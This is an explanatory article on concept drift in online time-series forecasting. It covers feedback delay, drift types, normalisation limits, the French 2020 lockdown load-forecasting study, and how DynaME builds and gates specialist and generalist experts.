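# Concept drift in online time-series forecasting and the fallback from specialist to generalist experts

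## Forecasting a stream of data with several models

In online forecasting, a model predicts a stream of data, such as electricity demand or road traffic, and keeps learning as new data arrive. The main difficulty is concept drift, a change over time in the process that generates the data, which makes past patterns less predictive. One response is to run several predictors and combine their forecasts, which researchers call a mixture of experts. Some of the experts are specialists, each fitted to one recurring pattern or period, such as the weekly cycle. Another expert, the generalist, trains on the whole stream and serves as the default when the specialists fail. It still predicts only that one stream, so "generalist" here does not mean a general-purpose AI.

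Such a system needs a way to detect when its specialists have stopped working and a rule for how much to rely on the generalist when they do. The fullest statement of such a rule is DynaME, which Hong, Chae and colleagues (2026) describe in *Dynamic Multi-period Experts for Online Time Series Forecasting*.

### Windows, horizons and scores

A model that forecasts a town's hourly electricity demand reads the last L observations, its lookback window, and predicts the next H, its horizon. With L = 96 and H = 24, it reads four days and forecasts one. Both values are common in the research. Hong and colleagues fix L at 96 and test horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps, and Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) use 96 and 24 in *Training on the Future*. The model usually predicts all 24 values at once. It could instead forecast one hour, treat the result as an observation and forecast the next, but errors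 then accumulate over the horizon, as Zhao and Shen (2024) explain in *Proactive Model Adaptation Against Concept Drift for Online Time Series Forecasting*.

Researchers nearly always work with standardised data. Suppose the town's demand averaged 500 megawatts in the training period, with a standard deviation of 80. A reading of 620 megawatts becomes (620 − 500) / 80 = 1.5. This puts large and small consumers on one scale, which matters for the public electricity benchmark, a record of 321 clients from 2012 to 2014. Fentazi and colleagues calculate the mean and standard deviation from the pretraining data only, because later data would not be available in practice.

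The usual score is the mean squared error, or MSE. For one series and one forecast it is

MSE = (1/H) × [(ŷ₁ − y₁)² + … + (ŷ_H − y_H)²],

where ŷ is the forecast and y the outcome. A forecast that misses every hour by half a standard deviation scores 0.25. One that is perfect for 23 hours and misses the last by three standard deviations scores 9/24, or 0.375, which is worse. Squaring makes the MSE very sensitive to a few large misses.

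If a standardised series kept the mean and spread of its early data, always predicting the early mean would give an MSE of about 1, and repeating the last value would give at most 4. In tests by Fentazi and colleagues on the electricity benchmark, repeating the last observed hour scored 71.8, while repeating the value from the previous daily cycle scored 6.5. Demand must therefore have moved far outside its early range for at least some clients. An MSE of 4 can thus be a good result on this dataset and a very poor one on another.

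### One step of the stream

Suppose the reading for noon on Wednesday has just arrived. It completes the target of the forecast made at noon on Tuesday, which covered the hours from 1 p.m. on Tuesday to noon on Wednesday. The system can now compute the MSE of that forecast and use it to adjust the model's parameters. Then it reads the latest 96 observations and forecasts the hours up to noon on Thursday. It repeats these steps at 1 p.m.

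Li, Liu and colleagues (2027), in *Unmix Drift*, describe the same order, in which the new value completes an old target, the model updates, and then it forecasts. DynaME also follows this order, but it computes the error by rerunning the model on the old lookback window with the present parameters, instead of looking up the forecast it issued 24 hours earlier. The error is therefore that of the forecast the current model would have made from yesterday's data, which may differ from the one users received.

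At noon on Wednesday, every forecast made after noon on Tuesday is still incomplete. The forecast from 1 p.m. on Tuesday has 23 of its 24 outcomes, and the one from 11 a.m. on Wednesday has only one. Zhao and Shen give an example with H = 3, where a forecast made at step 5 covers steps 6, 7 and 8 and can't be fully scored until step 8. The newest complete pair of input and outcome at time t therefore comes from time t − H, a lag called the feedback delay. Some methods do learn from the finished part of an incomplete forecast. Letting a model learn from the unfinished part during a test is information leakage, because those outcomes do not exist yet.

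Fentazi and colleagues point out that metering, verification and data processing add further delay in real systems, so they treat H as the minimum delay and also test longer ones.

The delay limits what the scores can show after a change. Suppose the town's demand changes abruptly at 1 p.m. on Wednesday. The score computed at that hour covers one changed outcome and 23 old ones. The 2 p.m. score covers two changed outcomes, and by noon on Thursday all 24 outcomes in the score are changed. But each of the 24 scores computed over this period belongs to a forecast whose lookback window closed before the change. The system gets its first full score for a forecast that used any changed data at 1 p.m. on Thursday. Until then, rising errors can show that something has happened, but not how accurately the model forecasts once the change is in its input.

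Zhao and Shen tried to measure how much the delay increases forecast error. They updated three forecasting models on five datasets in two ways: with the newest complete pair, and with the pair from one step ago, which no real system could have. Updating with the newest complete pair gave an MSE 107% higher on average, but the increase varied widely. On the electricity data with H = 24, it was 1% for PatchTST, a Transformer that processes a series in short segments, and 370% for OneNet, which combines two forecasters. Zhao and Shen attribute the gap to drift during the H missing steps. Drift probably explains only part of it, since the models updated with the pair from one step ago had already trained on 23 of the 24 values they were about to forecast.

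The lookback window is always up to date, even when the scores arrive late. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a method that monitors the inputs immediately and learns from outcomes when they arrive. The method's accuracy still fell as the delay grew from one step to 2H, which is consistent with the concern that late outcomes may describe a regime that has already passed.

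### Kinds of drift

The standard definition of concept drift starts from the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, p(X, y). In the running example, X is the lookback window and y is the next 24 hours of demand. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) calls this distribution at a given moment the concept, and describes a drift by when the change begins and when it is complete.

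In an abrupt drift, the two points coincide. For example, a large factory closes overnight and the town's demand drops to a new level. An abrupt drift that replaces one lasting pattern with another is a regime change. In a gradual drift, the old and new concepts alternate for a time, with the new one appearing more and more often, as when offices empty on some Fridays, then on most. Cerqueira and colleagues distinguish both from incremental drift, in which one concept slowly changes into another, as when heat pumps spread through the town. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat incremental drift as a type of gradual drift.

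Recurring drift is a return to an earlier pattern. The term describes how familiar the pattern is, not how quickly it arrives, so it doesn't really belong on the same scale. For example, the switch from Friday to Saturday is both fast and familiar.

DynaME, by Hong and colleagues, classifies drift only by whether its pattern has appeared in the stream before (recurring) or is new (emergent). In their example of recurring drift, the change in road traffic from a Friday to a Saturday resembles the same change a week earlier more than it resembles the change from Thursday to Friday. Emergent drift occurs when, for example, a pandemic alters electricity consumption or a new transport line redirects local traffic. They present this as a redefinition of concept drift, which is a bit strong, since *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) had already separated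 drifts that introduce new concepts from those that bring back old ones. DynaME's contribution lies more in handling each kind with its own mechanism.

An ordinary weekend can count as drift when the lookback window is too short to include the previous one. At the end of Friday, a 96-hour window covers only Tuesday through Friday, so the model's knowledge of Saturdays must come from its training or from some longer record.

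The border between recurring and emergent drift is less clear than the examples suggest, and Hong and colleagues set no threshold for it. *Recall or Relearn?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does set one, though for classification rather than forecasting. Its system stores batches of old labelled data, and a drift counts as recurring if one of those batches serves the model nearly as well as data from the new period would. When the system decides whether to merge new data into a stored batch, it allows two percentage points of extra error. On this definition, the same change can be recurring for one model and new for another. In controlled tests, the model could relearn some concepts from 50 rows of data, while others took more than 1,000. Remembering the old pattern avoids a long recovery only for the concepts that are slow to relearn.

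Drift can also be classified by which part of p(X, y) has changed. In a heatwave, the town's demand may rise to levels the model has never had as input, while the relation between one day and the next stays the same. This change in the inputs, p(X), is called virtual drift. If many households start charging cars at night, a window that looks just like one from last year is followed by a different next day. This change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, p(y|X), is called real drift, and it makes the old model wrong even on familiar inputs. Cerqueira and colleagues note that a system can detect virtual drift from the inputs alone but typically needs outcomes to detect real drift. In forecasting, those outcomes arrive only after the feedback delay. The two kinds of drift often occur together, and they are especially hard to separate in forecasting because today's outcomes are part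 of tomorrow's lookback window.

A meter may fail for one hour and report a wild value. Gama and colleagues class such a one-off deviation as an outlier rather than drift, to which a model should not adapt. However, the first hour of a regime change can look exactly the same. Overlapping forecasts also prolong the effect of an outlier, because the bad hour lies in the target of 24 successive forecasts. If each of them misses it by six standard deviations, it adds 36/24 = 1.5 to every hourly MSE for a full day. A poorly designed rule could easily mistake these raised errors for a new regime.

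### Combining the experts

Suppose the system has a generalist, numbered 0, and k specialists. Each produces its own forecast, and the system issues the weighted sum

ŷ = ω₀ŷ₀ + ω₁ŷ₁ + … + ω_kŷ_k,

where no weight ω is negative and the weights add to one. The part that sets the weights is the gate. Usually it is a small neural network that computes a score gᵢ for each expert and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function, ωᵢ = exp(gᵢ) / [exp(g₀) + … + exp(g_k)]. Raising one expert's score raises its weight and lowers all the others.

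Suppose that, for demand at 6 p.m., the generalist forecasts 0.9 in standardised units, a specialist in the daily cycle forecasts 1.4 and a specialist in the weekly cycle forecasts 0.6. With weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the combined forecast is 0.18 + 0.70 + 0.18 = 1.06. Because the weights add to one and none is negative, the combined forecast always lies between the experts' lowest and highest forecasts. If actual demand is −1, the closest forecast that any choice of weights could have produced is 0.6, which is still off by 1.6. Changing the weights can reduce the error when some experts are wrong, but when all of them are wrong in the same direction, at least one has to be updated.

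The idea dates from the early 1990s. Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991), in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, trained many separate networks so that each learned to handle a subset of the training cases. They demonstrated the procedure on a vowel discrimination task, which it divided into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. Jordan and Jacobs (1991), in *Hierarchies of adaptive experts*, extended the scheme to nested regions. Other researchers applied gated experts to time series, including France's daily electricity demand.

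The approach is now popular in forecasting. Sun, Kudrat and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Mixture-of-Experts for Time Series Analysis* and report rapid growth in publications between 2021 and 2025. They sort gates mainly into dense ones, which use every expert for every forecast, and sparse ones, which save computation by running only the few experts with the highest scores. Large pretrained forecasting models such as Time-MoE and Moirai-MoE use sparse gates, while DynaME uses a dense one. Some designs also include shared experts, which are used for every input and hold knowledge that the other experts would otherwise have to duplicate. DynaME's generalist closely resembles these shared experts.

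Most of this work has little to do with online forecasting, however. According to Sun and colleagues, most mixtures for time series are trained once and cannot adapt after deployment. Their gates can choose among patterns learned in training as the input changes, but the experts stay fixed. MOOE, one of the exceptions in the survey, combines pretrained experts with experts that learn online and shifts weight towards those with the lowest accumulated loss.

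## Why a sudden change breaks a forecaster fitted to the past

A forecaster learns from past data the usual level of the series, the shape and timing of its cycles, and the relation between a lookback window and what follows it. A sudden change can make any of these wrong. The usual remedy is to rescale each window before it enters the model, but this mainly corrects for changes in level.

### When the level moves

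Suppose the town's model has learned to forecast each noon's demand as 0.8 times the previous noon's plus 100 megawatts. This rule works well while demand varies around 500 megawatts, because it pulls the forecast back towards normal after an unusual day. Then the large factory closes and demand settles at 400. The model now forecasts 0.8 × 400 + 100 = 420, and its forecasts will stay 20 megawatts too high until someone refits it.

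Instance normalisation addresses this by rescaling every lookback window x with the window's own mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model f reads the rescaled window, and the system then puts the level and spread back:

x̃ = (x − μ) / σ, and ŷ = σ f(x̃) + μ.

Once the window holds only data from after the closure, μ is about 400, and the model pulls its forecasts towards that level instead of 500. A lasting change in the spread affects the forecasts in the same way, through σ.

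Rescaling each input window by its own mean and standard deviation can greatly reduce forecast error. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) trained PatchTST on the electricity benchmark and tested it on later dates for the same clients, with a lookback of 168 hours and a horizon of 24. Scaling all the data with one fixed mean and standard deviation gave an MSE of 20.56. Rescaling each window cut it to 8.52, and also computing the training loss on the rescaled values cut it to 4.91. But on a road traffic benchmark, rescaling raised the MSE from 6.51 to 7.30 for sensors and dates outside the training data. Traffic levels in that benchmark differ little between periods and sensors, and rescaling made the training and test data less alike.

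Rescaling also discards information. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a signal with a ceiling. If the town's grid connection can carry at most 620 megawatts, a rise from 300 to 400 may continue to 500, while a rise from 500 to 600 has to stop at 620. After rescaling, the two windows can look identical, so the model has to make the same rescaled forecast for both.

The repair also takes time. Suppose the level jumps by three standard deviations and half of a 96-hour window still holds old data. The window's mean is then 1.5 standard deviations from the new level, and the step inside the window raises σ from 1 to about 1.8. A network can learn to recognise and correct for such a step only if its training data contained similar ones.

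### When the shape or period changes

Suppose a factory's demand follows its eight-hour shifts in a smooth wave, so that copying the value from eight hours ago gives a perfect forecast. The factory then moves to twelve-hour shifts. The copied value is now two-thirds of a cycle out of step, and the MSE in standardised units rises from 0 to 3. Always predicting the mean would give an MSE of 1. A 96-hour window has the same mean and standard deviation whether it holds twelve old cycles or eight new ones, so rescaling the window by these statistics does not reduce the error.

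Ye, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency Adaptive Normalization For Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, make the same point with a wave that gradually slows down. Their alternative removes the strongest cycles from each window, forecasts them with a small separate network and adds them back at the end. Across four forecasting models and eight datasets, it reduced the MSE by 8% to 38% on average. This helps when the new cycle is already visible in the window, but the small network has also learned from past data how such cycles continue.

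The rescaling also fails to correct other changes of shape, for similar reasons. *TimeAPN* (2026) points to rapid changes in the size or timing of a cycle, such as an evening peak that moves two hours later. *NoRIN* (2026) states more generally that subtracting one number and dividing by another can shift and stretch a distribution but can't reshape it, however well a method estimates the two numbers.

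### When the same input leads to a different outcome

Rescaling cannot correct real drift, such as the change in demand when many households start charging cars at night, because identical input windows remain identical after rescaling. Suppose the same window was followed by a midnight demand of 0 last year and 1 this year, in standardised units. A fixed model gives the same forecast both times. If it is trained equally on both years, it minimises its squared error by forecasting 0.5, which is wrong in both. More old data does not help, and a generalist trained on the whole stream can fail in the same way.

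Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, use the term "concept drift" only for this failure. They argue that forecasting research has concentrated on normalisation and largely neglected changes in the relation itself. Their method normalises first, then gives the model estimated patterns in outside variables over the forecast horizon. The other approach is to keep updating the model.

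Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2023) found in *OneNet*, using PatchTST, that normalisation and updating partly substitute for each other. On the electricity benchmark with a horizon of 48, removing instance normalisation raised the frozen model's MSE from 5.10 to 18.68, but the updated model's only from 5.06 to 5.66. On three other datasets, the updated model did better without normalisation at long horizons. Zhang and colleagues conclude that normalisation can slow adaptation, but the evidence is mixed. On one of the transformer temperature datasets, removing normalisation helped only the updated model, which fits their explanation. On the weather data, it helped the frozen model about as much, so something other than slow adaptation must be involved there. Information leakage in the test probably also makes all the updated models look more accurate than they are.

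### Stability against speed

Even a forecaster that does nothing except track the level has to choose how far back to look. Take one that predicts the next value as the mean of the last n values. The noise has a variance of 1, and the true mean suddenly jumps by 3. When m of the n values come from after the jump, the forecast is off by 3(1 − m/n) on average, and the expected squared error is

1 + 1/n + 9(1 − m/n)².

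The 1 comes from the noise in the next value, which no forecaster can avoid. The 1/n comes from estimating a mean from n noisy values, and the last term is the error the jump adds.

| Values seen since the jump | Expected squared error, n = 100 | Expected squared error, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.01 | 10.10 |
| 5 | 9.13 | 3.35 |
| 10 | 8.30 | 1.10 |
| 50 | 3.26 | 1.10 |
| 90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
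| 100 or more | 1.01 | 1.10 |

When the series is stable, the long window's squared error is 0.09 lower per step than the short window's. After a jump, it is higher for the next 90 steps. Over the whole recovery, the jump adds about 305 units of squared error for the long window and about 35 for the short one. The long window needs roughly 270 / 0.09 = 3,000 stable steps to make up the difference, so it does better overall only if jumps are more than about 3,000 steps apart, or about four months of hourly data.

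For windows of n₁ and n₂ values and a jump of δ noise standard deviations, the break-even spacing is close to δ²n₁n₂/3, provided that each window has time to recover between jumps. If the jump is 1 standard deviation instead of 3, the spacing falls to about 333 steps, or two weeks of hourly data.

A window of intermediate length is often better. If jumps of 3 arrive every 3,000 steps, a window of 32 values has an average squared error of about 0.065 above the unavoidable noise, compared with 0.11 for both the long and the short window. A forecaster given the time of the jump could do better by discarding all older values and averaging only the new ones. Its expected error would be 2.0 after one new value, compared with 8.4 for the short window and 9.8 for the long one. It would match the short window after ten new values and the long window after a hundred. Detecting a change is therefore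 worth much more than choosing a good fixed window.

### How much old data to keep after a break

Econometricians have studied the same choice as a problem of structural breaks, their term for sudden changes in a model's parameters. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that estimating the model only on data from after the break, which was the standard advice, need not give the best forecasts. Older data bias the estimates but also reduce their noise, and the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias. Their theory favours keeping more old data when the break is small, when the data are noisier after it than before, and when few new observations have arrived. It assumes that the model's inputs are unrelated to past, present and future noise, which is false when a model forecasts a series from its own past.

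By their formula, including old values in the moving-window example helps only when the break is small. With ten new values available and a jump of half a standard deviation, adding two or three old values is best and lowers the estimation error from 0.100 to about 0.090. With a jump of three standard deviations, it is best to use no old values.

In practice, the forecaster doesn't know when the break occurred or how large it was. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore compared several methods in 5,000 simulations for each type of break. One method estimates the date of the break and discards the data before it. Another, cross-validation, tries many starting points and keeps the one that would have best forecast the most recent quarter of the data. A third, pooling, averages the forecasts from windows of many lengths.

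With 100 observations and a large break halfway through, estimating the break date and discarding the older data cut the squared forecast error by 51% compared with using all the data. Cross-validation without a break date also cut it by 51%, and pooling cut it by 45%. For a smaller break, pooling reduced the error by 17.5% and discarding the older data reduced it by 14%, mainly because small breaks are hard to date. When there was no break, these methods raised the error by only 2% to 3%.

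The method built directly on the theory, which estimates how many old observations to keep, generally did slightly worse than discarding all of them. It needs the date and size of the break, and errors in both make its estimate inaccurate.

In one simulation, only the noise increased, late in the sample. Estimating a break date and keeping only the newer data raised the squared error by 21%, because the relation to be learned hadn't changed and the method discarded good data just when estimation had become harder. Forecast errors rise after a jump in either the noise or the mean, so a rule that reacts only to large errors can confuse the two.

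### The French lockdown of spring 2020

France's lockdown began at midday on 17 March 2020, but electricity use had already changed the day before. In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) studied how this change affected generalised additive models (GAMs), the type of model that their employer, the electricity company EDF, relied on most. A GAM adds up a separate effect for each input, such as a smooth curve for temperature. Theirs also used the type of day, the time of year, and the load one day and one week earlier. They trained one model for each half-hour of the day on data from January 2012 to August 2019.

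Before the lockdown, the forecasts missed actual demand by 1.39% on average. In the first month of lockdown the average miss was 4.83%, and from mid-April to early June it was 3.12%. The model kept overestimating demand, even though its inputs included the previous day's load.

The model failed largely because the relation between one day's demand and the next day's had changed. Demand on a normal Monday is much higher than on the Sunday before, and the model had learned this pattern. In lockdown, every day resembled a Saturday. When Obst and colleagues let the model's coefficients adjust to the new data, the coefficients on earlier loads were the ones that changed noticeably. Those for working days fell, especially Monday's, while Saturday's rose. Correcting only the overall level would probably have left much of this error.

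They tried several ways of adapting the model:

- **Exponential forgetting** keeps the shape of each learned effect but re-estimates a multiplier for it, giving older data less and less weight.
- **A Kalman filter** treats the same multipliers as quantities that drift over time and corrects them after each observation. In one version, the researchers also told the filter that a break occurred on 16 March, which made it far more willing to change at that point.
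- **Fine-tuning** starts from all the old coefficients and moves them a limited distance towards values that fit the new data.
- **Transfer from Italy** uses the fact that Italy's lockdown began a week earlier. The researchers fine-tuned an Italian model, scaled the changes in its coefficients to French consumption and added them to the French model.
- **The Saturday model** is the original GAM with every day labelled a Saturday.

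Finally, they combined all the forecasts with weights based on past performance. The table gives the average percentage error of each approach.

| Method | 1 Sept 2019 – 15 March 2020 | 16 March – 15 April | 16 April – 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GAM | 1.39 | 4.83 | 3.12 |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26 | 3.94 | 1.97 |
| Kalman filter | 1.26 | 3.66 | 1.89 |
| Kalman filter, told of the break | – | 2.73 | 1.62 |
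| Fine-tuning | – | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| Transfer from Italy | – | 4.11 | 6.09 |
| Transfer from Italy, then fine-tuning | – | 2.81 | 1.72 |
| Saturday model | 8.33 | 6.09 | 8.40 |
| Combination without the Saturday model | 1.28 | 3.01 | 1.44 |
| Combination with the Saturday model | 1.28 | 2.54 | 1.49 |

Unlike the short window in the worked example, the adaptive methods did not lose accuracy in calm times. Exponential forgetting and the ordinary Kalman filter both forecast better than the original GAM even before the lockdown. They adjusted only about ten multipliers for each half-hour, which takes far less data than relearning every curve, and the original model was probably already becoming slightly outdated.

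Giving the filter information about the break reduced its error in the first month from 3.66% to 2.73%. The transfer from Italy was most useful at the start. Over the first two days, its typical error (the square root of the MSE) was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 2,674 for the filter with that information and 3,005 for the original model. It then made the forecasts worse, because Italian consumption recovered faster than French consumption.

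The Saturday model was the least accurate model in the first month, yet adding it to the combination cut the error from 3.01% to 2.54%. Most of the other models predicted too much, so its low forecasts partly offset their errors. The lockdown counts as emergent drift, but the new pattern in France was partly an old pattern occurring on different days. A specialist can therefore be useful after an emergent drift even when its own forecasts are poor.

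The researchers supplied the date of the break and added the Saturday and Italian models to the combination on that day, so the study doesn't show that a system could have found the break by itself. They also used observed temperatures where a working system would have had only weather forecasts, so all the errors are somewhat lower than they would have been in operation.

Later work supports the general approach. *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* describes how adaptive Kalman-type models won a day-ahead load forecasting contest for the unstable period that began in spring 2020. The entry was designed as a compromise between models that follow recent values closely but ignore outside variables and models that learn complex effects from history but fail when conditions change.

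Breaks of this size are rare. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* covers French local loads from June 2014 to December 2021 and treats the second and third lockdowns as normal periods, because consumption changed strongly only during the first. With one such break in seven and a half years, a forecaster with a long memory would have a lower error on average. But average error is a poor guide for a grid operator, because Obst and colleagues warn that forecasts as bad as those of March 2020 threaten the network's operation.

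## Specialist experts and the patterns they are fitted to

DynaME fits each specialist to moments that lie one day, one week or some other period apart, and refits it at every step. It does this because giving recent data more weight works poorly for changes that recur on a schedule, such as the switch from Friday to Saturday.

Hong and colleagues motivate this design with a test on the road traffic benchmark. They compared PROCEED, Zhao and Shen's method for adapting a model to recent drift, with a linear regression that learned from only four past samples, one week apart. PROCEED was generally effective, but the regression was more accurate at some recurring changes. The clearest cases are around steps 7,500 and 7,700, where traffic switched to a pattern that had occurred before and PROCEED made large errors. Hong and colleagues plot only one stretch of data and don't report the regression's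 average error. Their results support adding a weekly specialist to an adaptive model, but don't show that the specialist could replace it.

A weekly specialist alone would not be enough either. Hong and colleagues also calculated the autocorrelation of two datasets, which measures how closely a series matches its own values a fixed number of steps earlier. On the electricity benchmark, the better match often alternates between 24 and 168 hours earlier. On the traffic data, it is mostly 168 hours earlier, though in some intervals the previous day is more informative than the previous week.

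### Building a specialist

DynaME first identifies cycles in a history buffer of the last M observations, where M is 336 or 672 (two or four weeks of hourly data). A Fourier transform expresses the buffer as a sum of waves, where wave i completes i cycles within the buffer. DynaME averages each wave's amplitude over all the series in the dataset and keeps the k waves with the highest averages, with k between 1 and 4.

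A wave with i cycles in M observations has a period of M/i. In a buffer of 672 hours, the weekly cycle is wave 4, because 672/4 = 168, and the daily cycle is wave 28. The paper gives the period as L/i, where L is the lookback window of 96, but L is probably a misprint for M. With L/i, the weekly wave would have a period of 24 hours and the daily wave a period of about 3. No period could exceed 96, yet the paper's own example is a weekly period of 168. *Long Input Sequence Network for Long Time Series Forecasting* (2024) defines the period as the reciprocal of the frequency, which agrees with M/i.

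The buffer can't represent every cycle exactly. The weather benchmark has a reading every ten minutes, so a day is 144 steps, but the nearest periods available with a 672-step buffer are 168 and 134. A specialist with a period of 168 steps would take its first sample four hours off the matching time of day, and its second eight hours off.

DynaME sorts the periods from longest to shortest and assigns one to each specialist. Each specialist collects up to n training pairs, each with an old lookback window and the H values that followed it. For a weekly period, the windows end 168 hours ago, 336 hours ago and so on. If every pair has to fit inside the buffer, a weekly specialist has three pairs when M is 672 and one when M is 336.

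The shared backbone turns each window into D features. Let Z be the n × D matrix of features from the old windows, Y the n × H matrix of outcomes and z the features of the current window. The specialist is a matrix W that converts features into forecasts, and ridge regression chooses it by minimising

‖Y − ZW‖² + λ‖W‖².

The second term discourages large coefficients, though with λ = 0.0001 its influence is slight. The direct solution is W = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ZᵀY, which requires inverting a D × D matrix at a cost of order D³. DynaME uses the equivalent dual form, which gives the forecast without computing W:

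ŷ = zZᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y.

The dual form inverts only an n × n matrix, which takes on the order of n³ operations. With D = 512 and n = 8, that is roughly 512 operations, compared with about 134 million for a D × D matrix. The saving over a whole step is far smaller, probably because the backbone has to process all the old windows either way. Hong and colleagues measured a DynaME step as 2.6 to 2.7 times faster with the dual form. A DynaME step takes 15% to 19% longer than a PROCEED step.

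In the dual form, the product zZᵀ measures how similar the current window is to each training window, and the specialist's forecast is a weighted sum of the outcomes that followed those training windows. Because n is much smaller than D and λ is tiny, the specialist usually reproduces its training outcomes almost exactly, including any noise in them.

### A specialist with one feature

Suppose the backbone produces a single feature z, the amount by which the past day's demand exceeded its usual level. The specialist forecasts y, the same quantity for the next day. Ridge regression then reduces to one slope:

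w = (z₁y₁ + … + z_ny_n) / (z₁² + … + z_n² + λ), and ŷ = wz.

A weekly specialist has three samples, written as (z, y) from oldest to newest: (1, 0.9), (2, 1.5) and (−1, −0.9). Ignoring λ, the fitted line has slope (0.9 + 3.0 + 0.9) / (1 + 4 + 1) = 0.8 and misses each sample by 0.1. If z is 1.5 today, the forecast for tomorrow is 1.2.

Now suppose a new tariff makes electricity more expensive after a day of high demand, so that low demand follows high demand and the relation becomes y = −0.8z. Tomorrow's outcome is −1.2, and the specialist's squared error is 2.4² = 5.76. A forecast of zero, the usual level, would have had a squared error of 1.44. The specialist's own samples don't show the problem, because the line still fits all of them to within 0.1.

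The slope recovers slowly. A week later, the sample (1.5, −1.2) replaces the oldest one and the slope falls to 0.29, which still has the wrong sign. If the following week adds (1, −0.8), the slope becomes −0.4. It reaches −0.8 only in the third week, when the last old sample is replaced. A daily specialist with three samples would go through the same stages in three days.

### The gate and its simpler versions

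DynaME's softmax gate is a two-layer network that takes the backbone's features of the current window as input. It does not receive the periods, the individual forecasts or any measure of how well a specialist fits its samples. The periods are sorted, so the first specialist always has the longest one. This keeps the roles fairly stable, but the longest period could be one week at one step and two weeks at the next.

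The gate learns from the error of the combined forecast. For a single forecast value, the derivative of the squared error with respect to expert i's score is

2(ŷ − y) ωᵢ (ŷᵢ − ŷ).

In the earlier example, the generalist predicted 0.9, the daily specialist 1.4 and the weekly specialist 0.6. Their weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 gave a combined forecast of 1.06. If demand turns out to be 0.7, the derivatives for their scores are about −0.02, 0.12 and −0.10. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so weight shifts from the daily specialist mainly to the weekly one. The correction comes only after the feedback delay. It is also very small for an expert with almost no weight, even if that expert's forecast was the best, because the derivative includes the factor ωᵢ.

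Hong and colleagues compared the gate with three simpler versions. The first is a simple average of all the experts. The second, the "learnable gate", learns one set of weights and applies it to every input. Sun and colleagues would class both as ungated, because the input doesn't affect the weights. The third, the "detached gate", does respond to the input, but it uses the raw window instead of the backbone's features. In a separate test, Hong and colleagues kept the full gate and fixed the periods at one day and one week. The table shows the MSE of each version with PatchTST and a horizon of 24, and adds PROCEED for comparison. ETTh2 and ETTm1 record the oil temperature and load of electricity transformers, ETTh2 every hour and ETTm1 every 15 minutes.

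| Dataset | Simple average | Learnable gate | Detached gate | Full gate, fixed periods | Full gate, dynamic periods | PROCEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 3.001 | 2.556 | 2.201 | 1.855 | 1.676 | 1.711 |
| ETTm1 | 0.467 | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.460 | 0.439 | 0.494 |
| Traffic | 0.407 | 0.386 | 0.386 | 0.378 | 0.376 | 0.395 |
| Electricity | 4.962 | 4.327 | 4.593 | 4.355 | 4.073 | 4.153 |
| Weather | 1.005 | 0.906 | 0.941 | 0.886 | 0.845 | 0.855 |

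The gate matters much more on some datasets than on others. Replacing it with a simple average raises the MSE by 79% on ETTh2 but by only 8% on the traffic data, where the daily and weekly cycles are strong and the specialists are presumably rarely far wrong. DynaME does worse than PROCEED on ETTh2, electricity and weather if it uses fixed periods or any of the simpler gates, so its lead on those datasets depends on getting both the weights and the periods right.

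The gate comparison is harder to interpret because the paper does not state whether the simpler versions kept the full gate's safeguard, which raises the generalist's weight when recent errors jump. Without the safeguard, the full gate scored 4.905 on the electricity data, worse than the learnable gate's 4.327. Either the simpler versions kept the safeguard, or weights that respond to the input do not improve results on that dataset.

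### Dynamic or fixed periods

Dynamic periods beat fixed ones on all five datasets. Fixing the periods raises the MSE by 11% on ETTh2 but only 0.5% on traffic. With no figures for the variation between runs, the traffic result is best treated as a tie. The fixed version also has only two specialists, while the dynamic version could have up to four, tuned for each dataset, so some of the dynamic version's advantage may come from the extra specialists.

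The weather result is puzzling because the dynamic method wins by 5% even though it can't represent the daily cycle exactly in that data. A week of weather data is 1,008 steps, longer than either buffer, so a weekly specialist restricted to the same buffer would have no samples. If Hong and colleagues ran the test this way, it was easy for dynamic periods to win.

Other researchers prefer to set the periods by hand. *Forecasting as Rendering* (2026) takes them from domain knowledge because Fourier estimates may be sensitive to noise. *Long Input Sequence Network for Long Time Series Forecasting* calls the period-finding module of TimesNet, an earlier forecasting model, unstable and recommends preset values. DynaME selects its periods much as TimesNet does, though its gate can give little weight to a specialist with a useless period.

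That ability probably explains why the number of specialists matters little once there are enough. On ETTh2 and ETTm1, Hong and colleagues found that one specialist was too few and the error fell and then levelled off as they added more. The error was more sensitive to the number of samples per specialist. Up to 8 or 12 worked best, while 4 gave too little information and 16 brought in data that were too old. For a daily specialist on hourly data, the best range covers the last 8 to 12 days. A weekly specialist can't fit that many samples into the buffer, so the result must reflect the shorter periods.

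### Storing specialists instead of refitting them

*Continuous Evolution Pool* (Zhan, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes CEP, a system that keeps its specialists between forecasts, whereas DynaME discards them after each one. CEP maintains a pool of complete forecasting models and labels each with the mean and standard deviation of the windows it has handled. For a new window, CEP finds the model with the closest label, and only that model forecasts and learns. If the window's mean is more than three of the label's standard deviations from its mean, CEP copies the model and trains the copy on the new regime. This check uses only inputs, so CEP does not have to wait for outcomes.

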